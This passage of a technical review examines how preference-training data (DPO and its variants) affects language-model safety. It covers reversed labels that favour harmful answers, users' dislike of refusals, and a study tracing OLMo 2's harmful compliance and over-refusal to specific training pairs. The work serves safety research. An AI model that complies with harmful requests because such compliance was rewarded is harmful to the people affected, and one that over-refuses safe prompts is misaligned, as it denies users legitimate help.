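APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits pairs whose chosen response is better than what the model usually writes. APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers it more for the rejected one. It suits pairs whose chosen response is worse than what the model usually writes.

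The table applies these losses to the three outcomes that have the same DPO loss. The top of each column shows the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer. Training favours lower values, and only values in the same row are comparable. The KTO row assumes a baseline of zero and equal weights. The SFT term in the row below DPO is −0.1 times the refusal's log-probability.

| Method | What the data must supply | −24 and −40 | −20 and −36 | −6 and −22 |
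|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | undesirable responses | −40 | −36 | −22 |
| NPO | undesirable responses | 3.06 | 4.41 | 13.86 |
| KTO | responses labelled desirable or undesirable | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| DPO | pairs | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| DPO with an SFT term | pairs with a chosen response worth imitating | 2.62 | 2.22 | 0.82 |
| APO-zero | pairs with a chosen response better than the model's own | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
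| APO-down | pairs with a chosen response worse than the model's own | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared APO-zero and APO-down with DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. On their revised pairs, where a stronger model had improved the chosen response, APO-zero raised the average score by 2.93 points, while DPO lowered it by 1.68 and APO-down by 5.22. On UltraFeedback pairs, where weaker models had written about 80% of the chosen responses, APO-down raised the score by 0.64 points, while DPO lowered it by 0.74 and APO-zero by 1.99. Within each dataset, the three methods ranked in the same order on a second version of the benchmark.

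The APO experiments didn't test safety, but the same reasoning applies to it. APO-zero would suit a pair with a good refusal and a harmful answer. In the many PKU-SafeRLHF pairs where both responses are unsafe, APO-zero would make the chosen harmful answer more likely, whereas APO-down would make both less likely but still wouldn't supply the missing refusal.

### Recent repairs and their limits

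A common fix for DPO is to add an SFT term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this stopped refusal rates from dropping, though filtering the data raised them more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a loss of this kind. The chosen responses' implicit reward ($r_c$ in the APO formulas) stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while the rejected responses' reward fell to −14.2. Keeping the chosen responses likely didn't prevent the model from losing ability on tasks outside the training target.

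*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the drift penalty from which DPO is derived, to try to stop the probabilities of both responses from falling towards zero. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimizer instead of the loss. It attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and limits movement along them.

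*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering out difficult pairs and proposes MixDPO, which keeps them in a training schedule based on difficulty. With Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, MixDPO did better than DPO with an SFT term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps pairs of very similar responses, but uses them as hints about which direction is better instead of putting them into a DPO-style loss. A small difference between two good answers may well be worth learning in general-purpose data, but it is much less clear that a model can learn anything about safety from a pair of near-identical refusals.

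## Do more or worse negative examples make a model safer?

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether giving a model more rejected responses, or more harmful ones, makes it safer. Some improved their models by adding negative examples. Others found that the quality of the chosen response matters much more, or that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair should differ as little as possible. They disagree partly because most of them measured general quality and only a few tested for harmful answers.

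### Learning from unsafe responses

The most direct case for negative examples comes from Duan and colleagues. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), keeps the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF that human annotators labelled unsafe and throws away the ones they preferred. The team distrusted the preferred responses because many of them are harmful too. A toxicity classifier flagged 34% of those in HH-RLHF and 8% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. (The 8% is probably far too low, because by the team's own count both responses are unsafe in 47% of PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs.)

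D2O replaces the discarded responses with the model's own. For each of about 14,000 prompts, the team sampled 11 responses after adding a moral instruction to the start of the prompt, such as a request to avoid anything dangerous, illegal or racist. The loss resembles DPO's but uses the average log-ratio of the 11 responses in place of the chosen response's. Averaging reduces the effect of any single harmful response among the 11.

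The team trained Alpaca-7B in several ways and scored its answers with a cost model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels. Lower scores mean safer answers.

| Training | Penalizes unsafe responses | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Alpaca-7B) | no | 1.36 |
| SFT on human-preferred responses | no | −0.35 |
| SFT on the model's own responses, sampled with moral instructions | no | −1.44 |
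| Gradient ascent | yes | 1.21 |
| Bounded penalty, as in NPO | yes | −0.91 |
| DPO, human-preferred responses as chosen | yes | −1.02 |
| DPO, the model's own responses as chosen, sampled with moral instructions | yes | −2.97 |
| D2O | yes | −4.27 |
| D2O, own responses sampled without moral instructions | yes | 1.09 |

Negative examples seem to have helped. With human-preferred responses as the good examples, harmfulness was −0.35 after SFT and −1.02 after DPO, which also penalized the unsafe responses. With the model's own responses instead, it was −1.44 after SFT and −2.97 after DPO. SFT also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, from 38.6 to 33.2 in one case and 27.0 in the other, while DPO and D2O left it almost unchanged. Neither comparison isolates the effect of negative examples, because the training method changed along with the data,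 as it did when Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with SFT.

The same results also support the researchers who put the most weight on good responses. The two DPO runs penalized the same unsafe responses, yet harmfulness fell from −1.02 to −2.97 when the team replaced the human-preferred responses with the model's own. That drop is larger than either gain from adding negatives, although the second run also had 11 pairs per prompt instead of one.

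Duan and colleagues conclude that human-labelled negatives matter more than human-labelled positives, partly because DPO with human-labelled negatives did much better than DPO on pairs that Alpaca wrote and GPT-3.5 labelled, which scored −0.73. But the chosen responses also differed between those two runs, so the gap can't be credited to the negatives alone.

In the last row of the table, Alpaca wrote its responses without the moral instructions. The 11 responses that training compared with each unsafe example were then often unsafe too, and almost all of the benefit disappeared. The result was even worse than that of the bounded penalty, which doesn't compare the unsafe response with anything. A human-labelled negative example did little good here when the responses it was compared with were also harmful.

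The team also ran DPO on the full training set, which has 297,394 pairs for the same 14,016 prompts. This model scored −3.16, compared with −1.02 for one pair per prompt. More pairs therefore made the model safer, but each pair added both a chosen and a rejected response, so the gain can't be credited to the negative examples alone. D2O did better still with far fewer human labels.

These scores depend on a cost model that was right on only about 70% of its own test data and was trained on the same dataset as the models it scored. Human ratings give the ranking some independent support. Two raters, who didn't know which model wrote which answer, compared the original Alpaca, DPO on the full data and D2O on 200 test prompts, and rated D2O's answers the least harmful.

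### Sixteen negatives for one good response

Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, tested the effect of the amount of negative data more directly. They kept one good response per prompt and increased the number of rejected ones from 1 to 16. In their method, Self-Contrast, a model that has already had SFT generates 32 or 64 responses to each prompt. A separate embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so their meanings can be compared, then finds the ones least similar to the SFT response. These become the rejected responses for DPO, so no person or judge model has to label anything.

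The argument for using more negative examples is that good responses to a prompt tend to be alike, while bad ones can be bad in many ways. If someone asks for a list of swear words, nearly every good response is a refusal, but the bad responses could contain any swear words. A pair of one good and one bad response shows the model only one way to go wrong, so adding negatives shows it more of them.

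Liu and colleagues turned this into a theorem about noise in the gradient. Each pair pushes the model's parameters in a slightly different direction, and training works better when the average push is close to the one that unlimited data would give. Let $\sigma_c^2$ be the variance of the pushes from chosen responses and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance from rejected ones. If the two vary independently, the noise from one chosen response with $m$ negatives, and from $l$ ordinary pairs, is

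$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2}{l}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_c^2$ is 1 and $\sigma_r^2$ is 9. Nine negatives for one chosen response give a noise of 2, the same as five ordinary pairs. Even an unlimited supply of negatives can't reduce the noise below 1, the level that ten ordinary pairs reach. Additional negatives therefore help less and less, and their benefit levels off sooner if good responses vary a lot.

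The theorem is only about noise, though. If the chosen response is a failure such as "I don't understand the question", as it often is in HH-RLHF, more negatives will push the model towards that failure more reliably.

The Self-Contrast team trained Mistral-7B on 16,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and used a reward model to compare its answers with the dataset's preferred responses. After SFT alone, the model won 40.0% of the comparisons. DPO on the original pairs raised this to 80.7%. Self-Contrast reached 82.3% with one negative per prompt, 83.7% with eight and 85.5% with sixteen. Using 16 times as many negatives therefore added about three percentage points. Some of that gain might come from training on the chosen response more often, since every extra pair repeats it.

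Most of HH-RLHF consists of ordinary requests for help, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a safety dataset. The reward model also doesn't count harmful answers, so a higher win rate could mean safer answers, clearer answers or both.

They also found that the most obviously bad responses were not the most useful negatives. Restricting the negatives to responses less similar to the good one meant that fewer acceptable responses were included by mistake. But when they kept only the least similar sixteenth, scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, got worse. They suggest that such responses are often off-topic or too easy to tell apart from the good one. For example, a model learns nothing about explosives by rejecting a reply about tulips.

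### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for the opposite position in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. For each prompt in UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2, a later version of the OpenAssistant data, they collected five responses and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on different pairings of these responses.

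When the rejected response was always the worst one in UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best one, worsening the rejected response from second-best to worst raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5. On the smaller Open Assistant set, improving the chosen response raised the score from 15.2 to 20.9, while changing the rejected one moved it by less than two points, in no consistent direction.

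Pairs with better chosen responses often have a wider quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the team also tested the effect of the gap separately. Replacing the rejected responses with worse ones while keeping the chosen responses the same raised scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised scores by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

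However, Pan and colleagues did not test safety in these experiments. Their benchmarks cover general chat, knowledge, following instructions, mathematics and common falsehoods. The "worst" responses were the ones that a general reward model scored lowest, so they could include wrong or careless answers to harmless questions. The results show that a response doesn't need to be terrible to work as a rejected example, but they don't show whether a model needs to see harmful responses marked as wrong.

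The paper's own theory suggests that it might. If $p_c(y \mid x)$ and $p_r(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities of response $y$ among the chosen and the rejected responses to a prompt, and the two are drawn independently, the model that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Consider a made-up model whose responses are 40% good, 40% dull and 20% harmful. In the preference data, 90% of the chosen responses are good, 9% are dull and 1% are harmful. In dataset A, the rejected responses are 10% good, 89% dull and 1% harmful. In dataset B, they are 10% good, 45% dull and 45% harmful. With $\beta$ at 1 to keep the numbers readable, the formula gives these results:

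| Response | Before training | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Dull | 40% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Harmful | 20% | 5.2% | 0.1% |

Harmful responses are more than 40 times rarer with dataset B than with dataset A, but the share of good responses differs by only four percentage points. Someone who measured only good responses might reasonably conclude that the choice of rejected responses hardly matters. In dataset A, harmful responses are equally rare among the chosen and rejected responses, so the data doesn't discourage them, and their share falls only because the share of good responses rises so much.

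The formula describes the ideal end of training, and real models can behave differently. Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, but this result holds only if training can adjust each response's probability independently. In a real network, all responses share parameters, which is why Razin and colleagues saw "Yes" become more likely during training on data that contained only "No" and "Never".

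### The difference between two responses

A third group of researchers focuses less on how good or bad each response is than on how the two responses differ. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran the clearest test of this. They compared minimally revised pairs, in which the stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, produced the chosen response by editing an answer from Llama 3 8B Instruct, with pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch. Both sets used the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

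DPO on the answers written from scratch lowered the model's average score by 6.9 and 4.4 points on the two versions of MixEval-Hard, while DPO on the edited answers lowered the first score by 1.7 points and raised the second by 2.8. The answers written from scratch were good, since SFT on them raised the average score on both versions. DPO lowered the scores because it contrasted these answers with the model's own, which differed from them in many ways unrelated to quality.

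*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and drops the requirement that the chosen response be good. It argues that a model can learn from two weak responses if the difference between them points in a useful direction. Suppose a model's answers usually contain two factual errors, while the chosen responses contain three and the rejected ones six. Imitating the chosen responses would make the model worse, but comparing them with the rejected ones might still teach it that fewer errors are better. The paper cites earlier work by Yao and colleagues, who improved models on word puzzles and short biographies by training on pairs of wrong answers in which one was closer to the truth.

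This conflicts with D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' warning that a model can get worse if the chosen responses are worse than its own. Their data gives some support to both views. On their UltraFeedback pairs, where most chosen responses came from weaker models, DPO slightly lowered the average score on one version of MixEval-Hard but raised it by 2.9 points on the other. SFT on the same chosen responses did worse than DPO on both versions, so the model seems to have learned something from the comparison with rejected responses that it didn't learn from imitation.

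If delta learning worked for safety, the many PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with two unsafe responses would be more useful than they look. A model might learn to avoid harm by comparing a vague burglary plan with a detailed one, but it could just as easily learn to write shorter answers. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, DPO on pairs of two non-refusals lowered refusal rates. However, a reward model had ranked those responses, possibly not by harm, so the result doesn't rule out delta learning for safety.

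### Safety pairs from several models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, did measure harmful output, and they found that the source of the responses mattered a great deal. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After SFT on a mixture of general and safety data, each model had DPO on 10,000 prompts, with pairs from one of several sources:

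- The model wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.
- GPT-4o, a larger open model or the original dataset supplied the chosen response, and the model in training wrote the rejected one.
- A reward model picked the best and the worst from a pool of responses by 6 or 11 different models.

With prompts from UltraFeedback, the source made almost no difference to general ability. The average over five benchmarks was between 0.56 and 0.58 for every version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.63 for every version of Qwen 2.5 7B.

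With prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the differences were large. GPT-4o graded each model's answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only answers graded 5 counted as successful attacks. Models trained entirely on their own responses were the safest, followed by those trained on the pools. Models that took their chosen responses directly from GPT-4o, from a larger model or from the dataset were the least safe.

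Wang and colleagues think the models learned superficial cues. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could easily separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones. A model can reach a low loss on such data by learning GPT-4o's phrasing, without learning which requests to refuse. When the model wrote both responses itself, they had the same style, and the loss fell slowly.

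Style may not be the whole explanation, because the sources also differed in how the team picked the rejected response. For the self-written pairs and the pools, the team used a reward model to pick the worst response available. In the direct pairings, the rejected response was whatever the model in training wrote. If that model and GPT-4o both refused a burglary request, DPO would have lowered the probability of the model's own refusal. That could make the model less safe even if the two refusals had the same style, as with Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs. This might be why the pools beat the direct pairings despite drawing on more models. It can't explain why the self-written pairs beat the pools, since the team used a reward model for both.

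The models trained on human-preferred responses may also have learned harmful answers from the many unsafe ones in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Some developers now build preference data much as Wang and colleagues recommend. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese models whose preference pairs contain only responses written by the model being trained. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a judge model scored them. The team kept pairs whose scores differed enough, but removed any in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't learn from differences in length instead of quality.

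Only 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs for the smaller model (0.8%) come from the safety prompt source, and even these are not all negative examples of harm. The judge scored safety from 1 to 5, and a pair qualified if the better response scored above 3 and the worse one scored at least a point lower. A response that scored 4 could therefore be the rejected one if the other scored 5.

### Separating harm from general quality

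Several of these disagreements shrink when harm and general quality are considered separately. In another experiment, Duan and colleagues applied D2O to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, then repeated the training with higher-quality good responses that GPT-4o had checked. The helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78, but the harmfulness score improved only from −15.13 to −15.35. For Alpaca, by contrast, replacing unsafe comparison responses with mostly safe ones had changed harmfulness far more.

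Together, the two experiments suggest that a negative example reduces harm only if the chosen response paired with it is safe, and that improving that response further mostly makes the model more useful. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen response determines general quality, because Pan's group and Duan's group were largely measuring different things.

The results from Self-Contrast and *More is Less* can also both be right, though they seem to conflict. The Self-Contrast paper included a baseline that used the dataset's preferred response as the chosen one and an unfiltered response from the model as the rejected one. It won 78.5% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, nearly twice as many as SFT alone. *More is Less* used almost the same recipe with PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts and found it among the least safe. However, a reward model judged the HH-RLHF comparisons, and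 most of them were ordinary conversations, so the win rate gives little evidence of how the model handles harmful requests.

Studies also disagree about how the chosen responses affect a model's general quality. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, higher-quality chosen responses led to better models. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got much worse models from DPO when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses from scratch, and Wang and colleagues found that using a stronger model's responses made little difference on general tests. The starting models may explain some of this. Pan's and Wang's teams started from models that had only had SFT, whereas D'Oosterlinck and colleagues started from a finished chat model and trained it for 18 passes through the data, so it had less room to improve and could more easily get worse.

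Researchers also disagree about whether rejected responses add anything to imitation. Pan and colleagues prove that if the rejected responses come from the model as it trains, and $\beta$ is small, DPO is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses. The two methods also had similar AlpacaEval scores in their experiments, with 37.6 for DPO and 35.8 for further SFT on UltraFeedback, and 19.0 and 18.7 on Open Assistant. The large gains from Self-Contrast don't refute this, because Liu and colleagues compared it with the SFT model they started from, not with one that had more SFT on the same responses. Duan and colleagues' results suggest that rejected responses do add something when the goal is to reduce harm, but their unsafe responses came from a dataset rather than from the model as it trained, so the proof doesn't apply.

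None of these experiments changes only the number or the severity of the harmful rejected responses. A suitable test would keep the prompts, the good refusals and the number of pairs fixed. In one set of runs, harmful answers would make up 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the rejected responses, and the rest would be safe but unhelpful. In another, every rejected response would be harmful, and only the severity would change. PKU-SafeRLHF already labels three levels of severity and could supply much of the material.

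Severe negative examples wouldn't necessarily make a model safer than milder ones would. A model that would never write detailed instructions for a bomb has little to learn from rejecting them, and Ren and Sutherland's work suggests that penalizing such an unlikely response mainly strengthens whatever the model already tends to say. Moderately harmful answers that the model might give could teach it more.

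The test would also need about 1,350 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful response rates of 10% and 7%. Wang and colleagues used 100. It should include harmless requests that look dangerous as well, because a model that refused everything would have a harmful response rate of 0%.

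## What happens when harmful responses are marked as preferred?

When the harmful response in a pair is marked as preferred, DPO has the opposite of its intended effect on safety, making that response more likely relative to the safer one. The loss is calculated from the label without any check that the label is correct.

DPO can give reversed pairs more weight than correct ones, because it gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking. Suppose the correct pairs have taught the model to prefer refusals, so that $h$, the scaled gap between the two log-ratios, is 2 on a typical correct pair and −2 on a typical reversed one. One reversed pair then gets about as much weight as seven correct ones.

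Training still favors refusal if most pairs for that kind of request are correct. When 10% of otherwise similar pairs are reversed, the loss is lowest if the model gives the refusal a 90% chance of being preferred. A small number of reversed pairs can therefore do a lot of damage if they are concentrated in one kind of request that has few correct pairs.

### Why people vote against refusals

Some reversed pairs accurately record what people like. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance, out of all the ways the chatbot turned down a request. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%, so participants seemed to care little whether the user meant harm.

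Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers (hallucinations). When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used chat logs from 15 models to estimate how a refusal affects users' behavior. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, and the estimates rely on this variation. They were precise for 13 combinations of a model and a set of logs. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The logs are not preference data, but a company that treated continued use as a sign of a good response would create a reversed pair whenever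 a user left after a justified refusal.

### Opposite labels in different datasets

Movva and colleagues measured how annotators treat refusals in several preference datasets. They used a model to turn each response into a list of numbers, subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder is a network that describes each difference with a few features from a learned set, here about 4 out of 32. A language model then described what pairs with high values of a feature had in common. A regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held fixed.

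The table shows some of the features that concern harmful requests.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
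| Tülu 3 mixture | fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 | 15% |

Movva and colleagues read the pairs from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) in which the refusal feature was strongest. They found justified refusals of toxic requests, and voters had overwhelmingly picked the unsafe alternative. Voters' preference for sexual content was unchanged after the team removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, so annoyance at refusals doesn't fully explain these votes. Kireyev cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 Arena votes, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%.

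Not every such vote is a mistake, though. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a written interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. One chatbot wrote it as a dark joke, and the other declined. A reasonable person might consider the refusal excessive, in which case marking the joke as harmful would add a labeling error instead of correcting one.

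In PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request lowers a response's chance of being preferred by 34 points. This is further evidence against Kumar and colleagues' claim that the dataset's labels are "effectively inverted", since inverted labels would raise that chance.

These figures are correlations, and they describe some datasets more completely than others. For Arena, the features captured 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance at predicting the votes. For HH-RLHF they captured only 30%, which leaves much of those annotators' choices unexplained.

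### What else Arena voters reward

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 Arena conversations using a list of traits written in advance. For each trait, a language model marked which response in a pair showed more of it, and the team compared these marks with the votes. They then calculated the trait's strength, which ranges from −1 to 1, by multiplying the agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the responses differ on that trait.

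Voters favoured responses with more structured formatting (0.17), more words (0.16), more accurate facts (0.11) and more confident statements (0.10). They disfavoured concise responses (−0.09), an avoidant tone (−0.07), admissions of uncertainty (−0.05) and refusals (−0.05).

The small figure for refusals is compatible with the 31-point drop that Movva and colleagues found, because voters can strongly dislike refusals even if refusals decide few votes overall. Suppose exactly one response refuses in only 8% of pairs, and the refusal loses 80% of those. The agreement beyond chance is then $(0.2 - 0.5)/0.5 = -0.6$, and multiplying by 0.08 gives a strength of about −0.05.

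A typical refusal is also short, plainly formatted and avoidant, so it starts at a disadvantage with anyone who likes the opposite.

### Judges that reward following instructions

Many developers now use a language model instead of people to label pairs, but these tastes still appear in the labels. Findeis and colleagues also studied MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same 10,000 pairs. All of them favoured longer and more formatted responses, GPT-4 Turbo most strongly. Its preference for structured formatting had a strength of 0.29, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for the human groups.

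Grading instructions can also lead a judge to prefer harmful responses. UltraFeedback's judge, for example, grades instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not harmlessness. Suppose a judge using these criteria gives a refusal 5 out of 5 for truthfulness and honesty but 1 for instruction-following and helpfulness, and gives a harmful answer 4 for everything. The harmful answer averages 4 and the refusal 3, so the pair is reversed even though each grade may be fair on its own terms.

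Picking the best of several responses increases the risk. If three models refuse a dangerous request and one complies, the compliant response is preferred under such a rubric, and the rejected response can only be a refusal. One permissive model in the pool is therefore enough to produce a reversed pair.

### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found that reversed pairs had affected OLMo 2, a widely used open model. Its DPO data contains 378,341 pairs. For each prompt, Ai2 collected responses from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them according to a rubric. Ai2 used the highest-graded response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

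After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model still refused most plainly worded harmful requests, but it was more likely to comply when the request included a harmless extra instruction. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 such requests from logs of real chats and sampled 100 responses to each. GPT-5-mini rated 7.63% of the responses harmful. Just before DPO, the SFT model gave almost no harmful responses to the same requests. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate after DPO was about 25%.

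Safety tests can easily miss this behaviour because they usually present harmful requests on their own. The behaviour is also consistent with a judge that rewards following instructions. An extra instruction can raise the score of a compliant response and lower that of a refusal, so reversed labels might be most common on these requests. Xiao and Aranguri don't test this explanation.

### Tracing the behaviour to training pairs

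They found the behaviour without looking for it, by comparing the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads text. For a test prompt $x$, let $y_0$ be the SFT model's response and $y_1$ the response after DPO. They fed both responses to the SFT model, averaged the activations over the tokens of each, and subtracted. They did the same for the chosen and rejected responses of each training pair $d$:

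$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar{a}(x, y_1) - \bar{a}(x, y_0), \qquad v_d = \bar{a}(x_d, y_c) - \bar{a}(x_d, y_r).$$

The first vector represents how the model's behaviour changed, and the second represents the change the training pair encourages. The cosine similarity of the two is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

Grouping prompts and training pairs with similar patterns of cosine similarity revealed several changes after DPO. The model used bold text about six times as often and gave longer replies to greetings. In another group, the model began complying with harmful requests it had previously refused, and the matching training pairs had a compliant response marked as chosen and a refusal marked as rejected.

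Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the training pairs using the average behaviour vector of 150 prompts that showed the problem. To check this vector, they added it to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with up to 29% of harmful requests that had an extra instruction, while its responses to harmful requests without one barely changed.

The researchers tested whether the top-ranked pairs caused the behaviour, since similar activations don't prove that they did. They changed the data and reran DPO from the SFT model each time. In the table, GSM8K tests school mathematics (higher is better), and the last column shows the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts.

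| Change to the DPO data | Harmful responses | GSM8K | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 72.5 | 6.8% |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.67% | 72.0 | 8.8% |
| 30,000 traced pairs removed | 2.86% | 72.9 | 9.2% |
| 3,000 pairs removed, picked by a toxicity judge | 3.48% | 71.9 | 10.0% |
| 30,000 random pairs swapped | 4.96% | 68.5 | 10.8% |
| 30,000 traced pairs swapped | 1.66% | 68.2 | 11.2% |
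| All pairs involving four source models removed | 1.17% | 74.2 | not reported |

Removing the traced pairs, which make up 8% of the data, cut the harmful response rate by 63%, while removing the same number of random pairs made little difference. This is strong evidence that pairs near the top of the ranking caused much of the behaviour. The test started from the full production dataset and, unlike tests of reward models, measured generated text.

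Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the traced pairs cut the rate by 78%, but not all of this reduction came from repairing reversed pairs. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, probably because wrong labels weaken everything the model learns from DPO, including the harmful behaviour. Swapping random pairs also moved the model's GSM8K score and its refusal rate on safe prompts back toward the SFT model's 53.8 and 14.4%.

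That would also explain the loss in mathematics, which was about the same for random and traced swaps. Many of the 30,000 traced pairs were probably labelled correctly. Swapping a correct pair teaches the model to prefer the worse answer, while removing it only loses one example.

With 3,000 traced pairs, swapping lowered the rate to 6.38%, whereas removal lowered it to 5.13%. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that overcoming the noise requires a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs. This doesn't explain why removal worked better, since removal adds no correct labels. The difference may be partly due to chance. The rate after removing random pairs varied between 6.67% and 8.18% depending on how many they removed, so a difference of about one percentage point between two training runs is weak evidence of a real effect.

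### Simpler ways to find reversed pairs

The toxicity judge in the table is a more obvious method. A language model scored the toxicity of both responses in every pair, and the researchers removed the pairs in which the chosen response's toxicity most exceeded the rejected one's. Removing just 3,000 pairs, or 0.8% of the data, more than halved the harmful response rate. Removing 30,000 lowered it no further (3.61%), presumably because few clearly reversed pairs were left. The judge worked better than the activation method when few pairs were removed, but scoring the whole dataset cost about $500, compared with $30 for the activation method.

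Removing every pair that involved any of four source models gave the lowest rate of all. The models were two versions of InternLM 2.5, Gemma 2 27B, and GPT-4o, which also graded the responses. All four were overrepresented among the chosen responses in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. But the comparison with the other rows isn't fair, because these models wrote 92,622 of the dataset's chosen responses, so removing their pairs discarded at least a quarter of the data. There was also no control that left out four random models.

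Most of the discarded pairs were probably harmless, too. Only 1.4% of the larger InternLM model's chosen responses were among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, compared with 0.8% for the dataset as a whole. Dropping a source model is an imprecise fix, although in this case it didn't lower the mathematics score.

Xiao and Aranguri retrained only OLMo 2 7B and studied only one harmful behaviour, because few developers release the data and intermediate models needed for such a test. They also applied their clustering method to OLMo 3 7B and found a weakness to harmful roleplay. On the prompts in that group, the rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after it. The method had selected those prompts because the model's behaviour changed on them, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The researchers did not retrain OLMo 3 to confirm the cause.

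The harm in OLMo 2 may also be fairly mild on average. In one traced training pair, a user asks for an insult about someone called Toby. The chosen response calls him "dumber than a turnip", and the rejected one is a refusal. Swapping the labels on that pair would arguably teach the model to over-refuse.

### Relabelling Arena votes

Movva and colleagues tried a similar repair on Arena's votes. They swapped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. They tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model gives the best response the highest score.

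Without any swaps, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions. Random guessing would get 25%, so it had learned from the votes to prefer the wrong responses. After 1,000 swaps, it was right on 46.2%, and its accuracy on other subjects did not change noticeably.

The repaired reward model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions. RewardBench 2 also contains no text generated by a model in training, so the experiment doesn't show how much safer a chatbot would become if trained with the repaired reward model. The OLMo 2 experiment did test generated text, and removing a small number of reversed pairs made a clear difference there.

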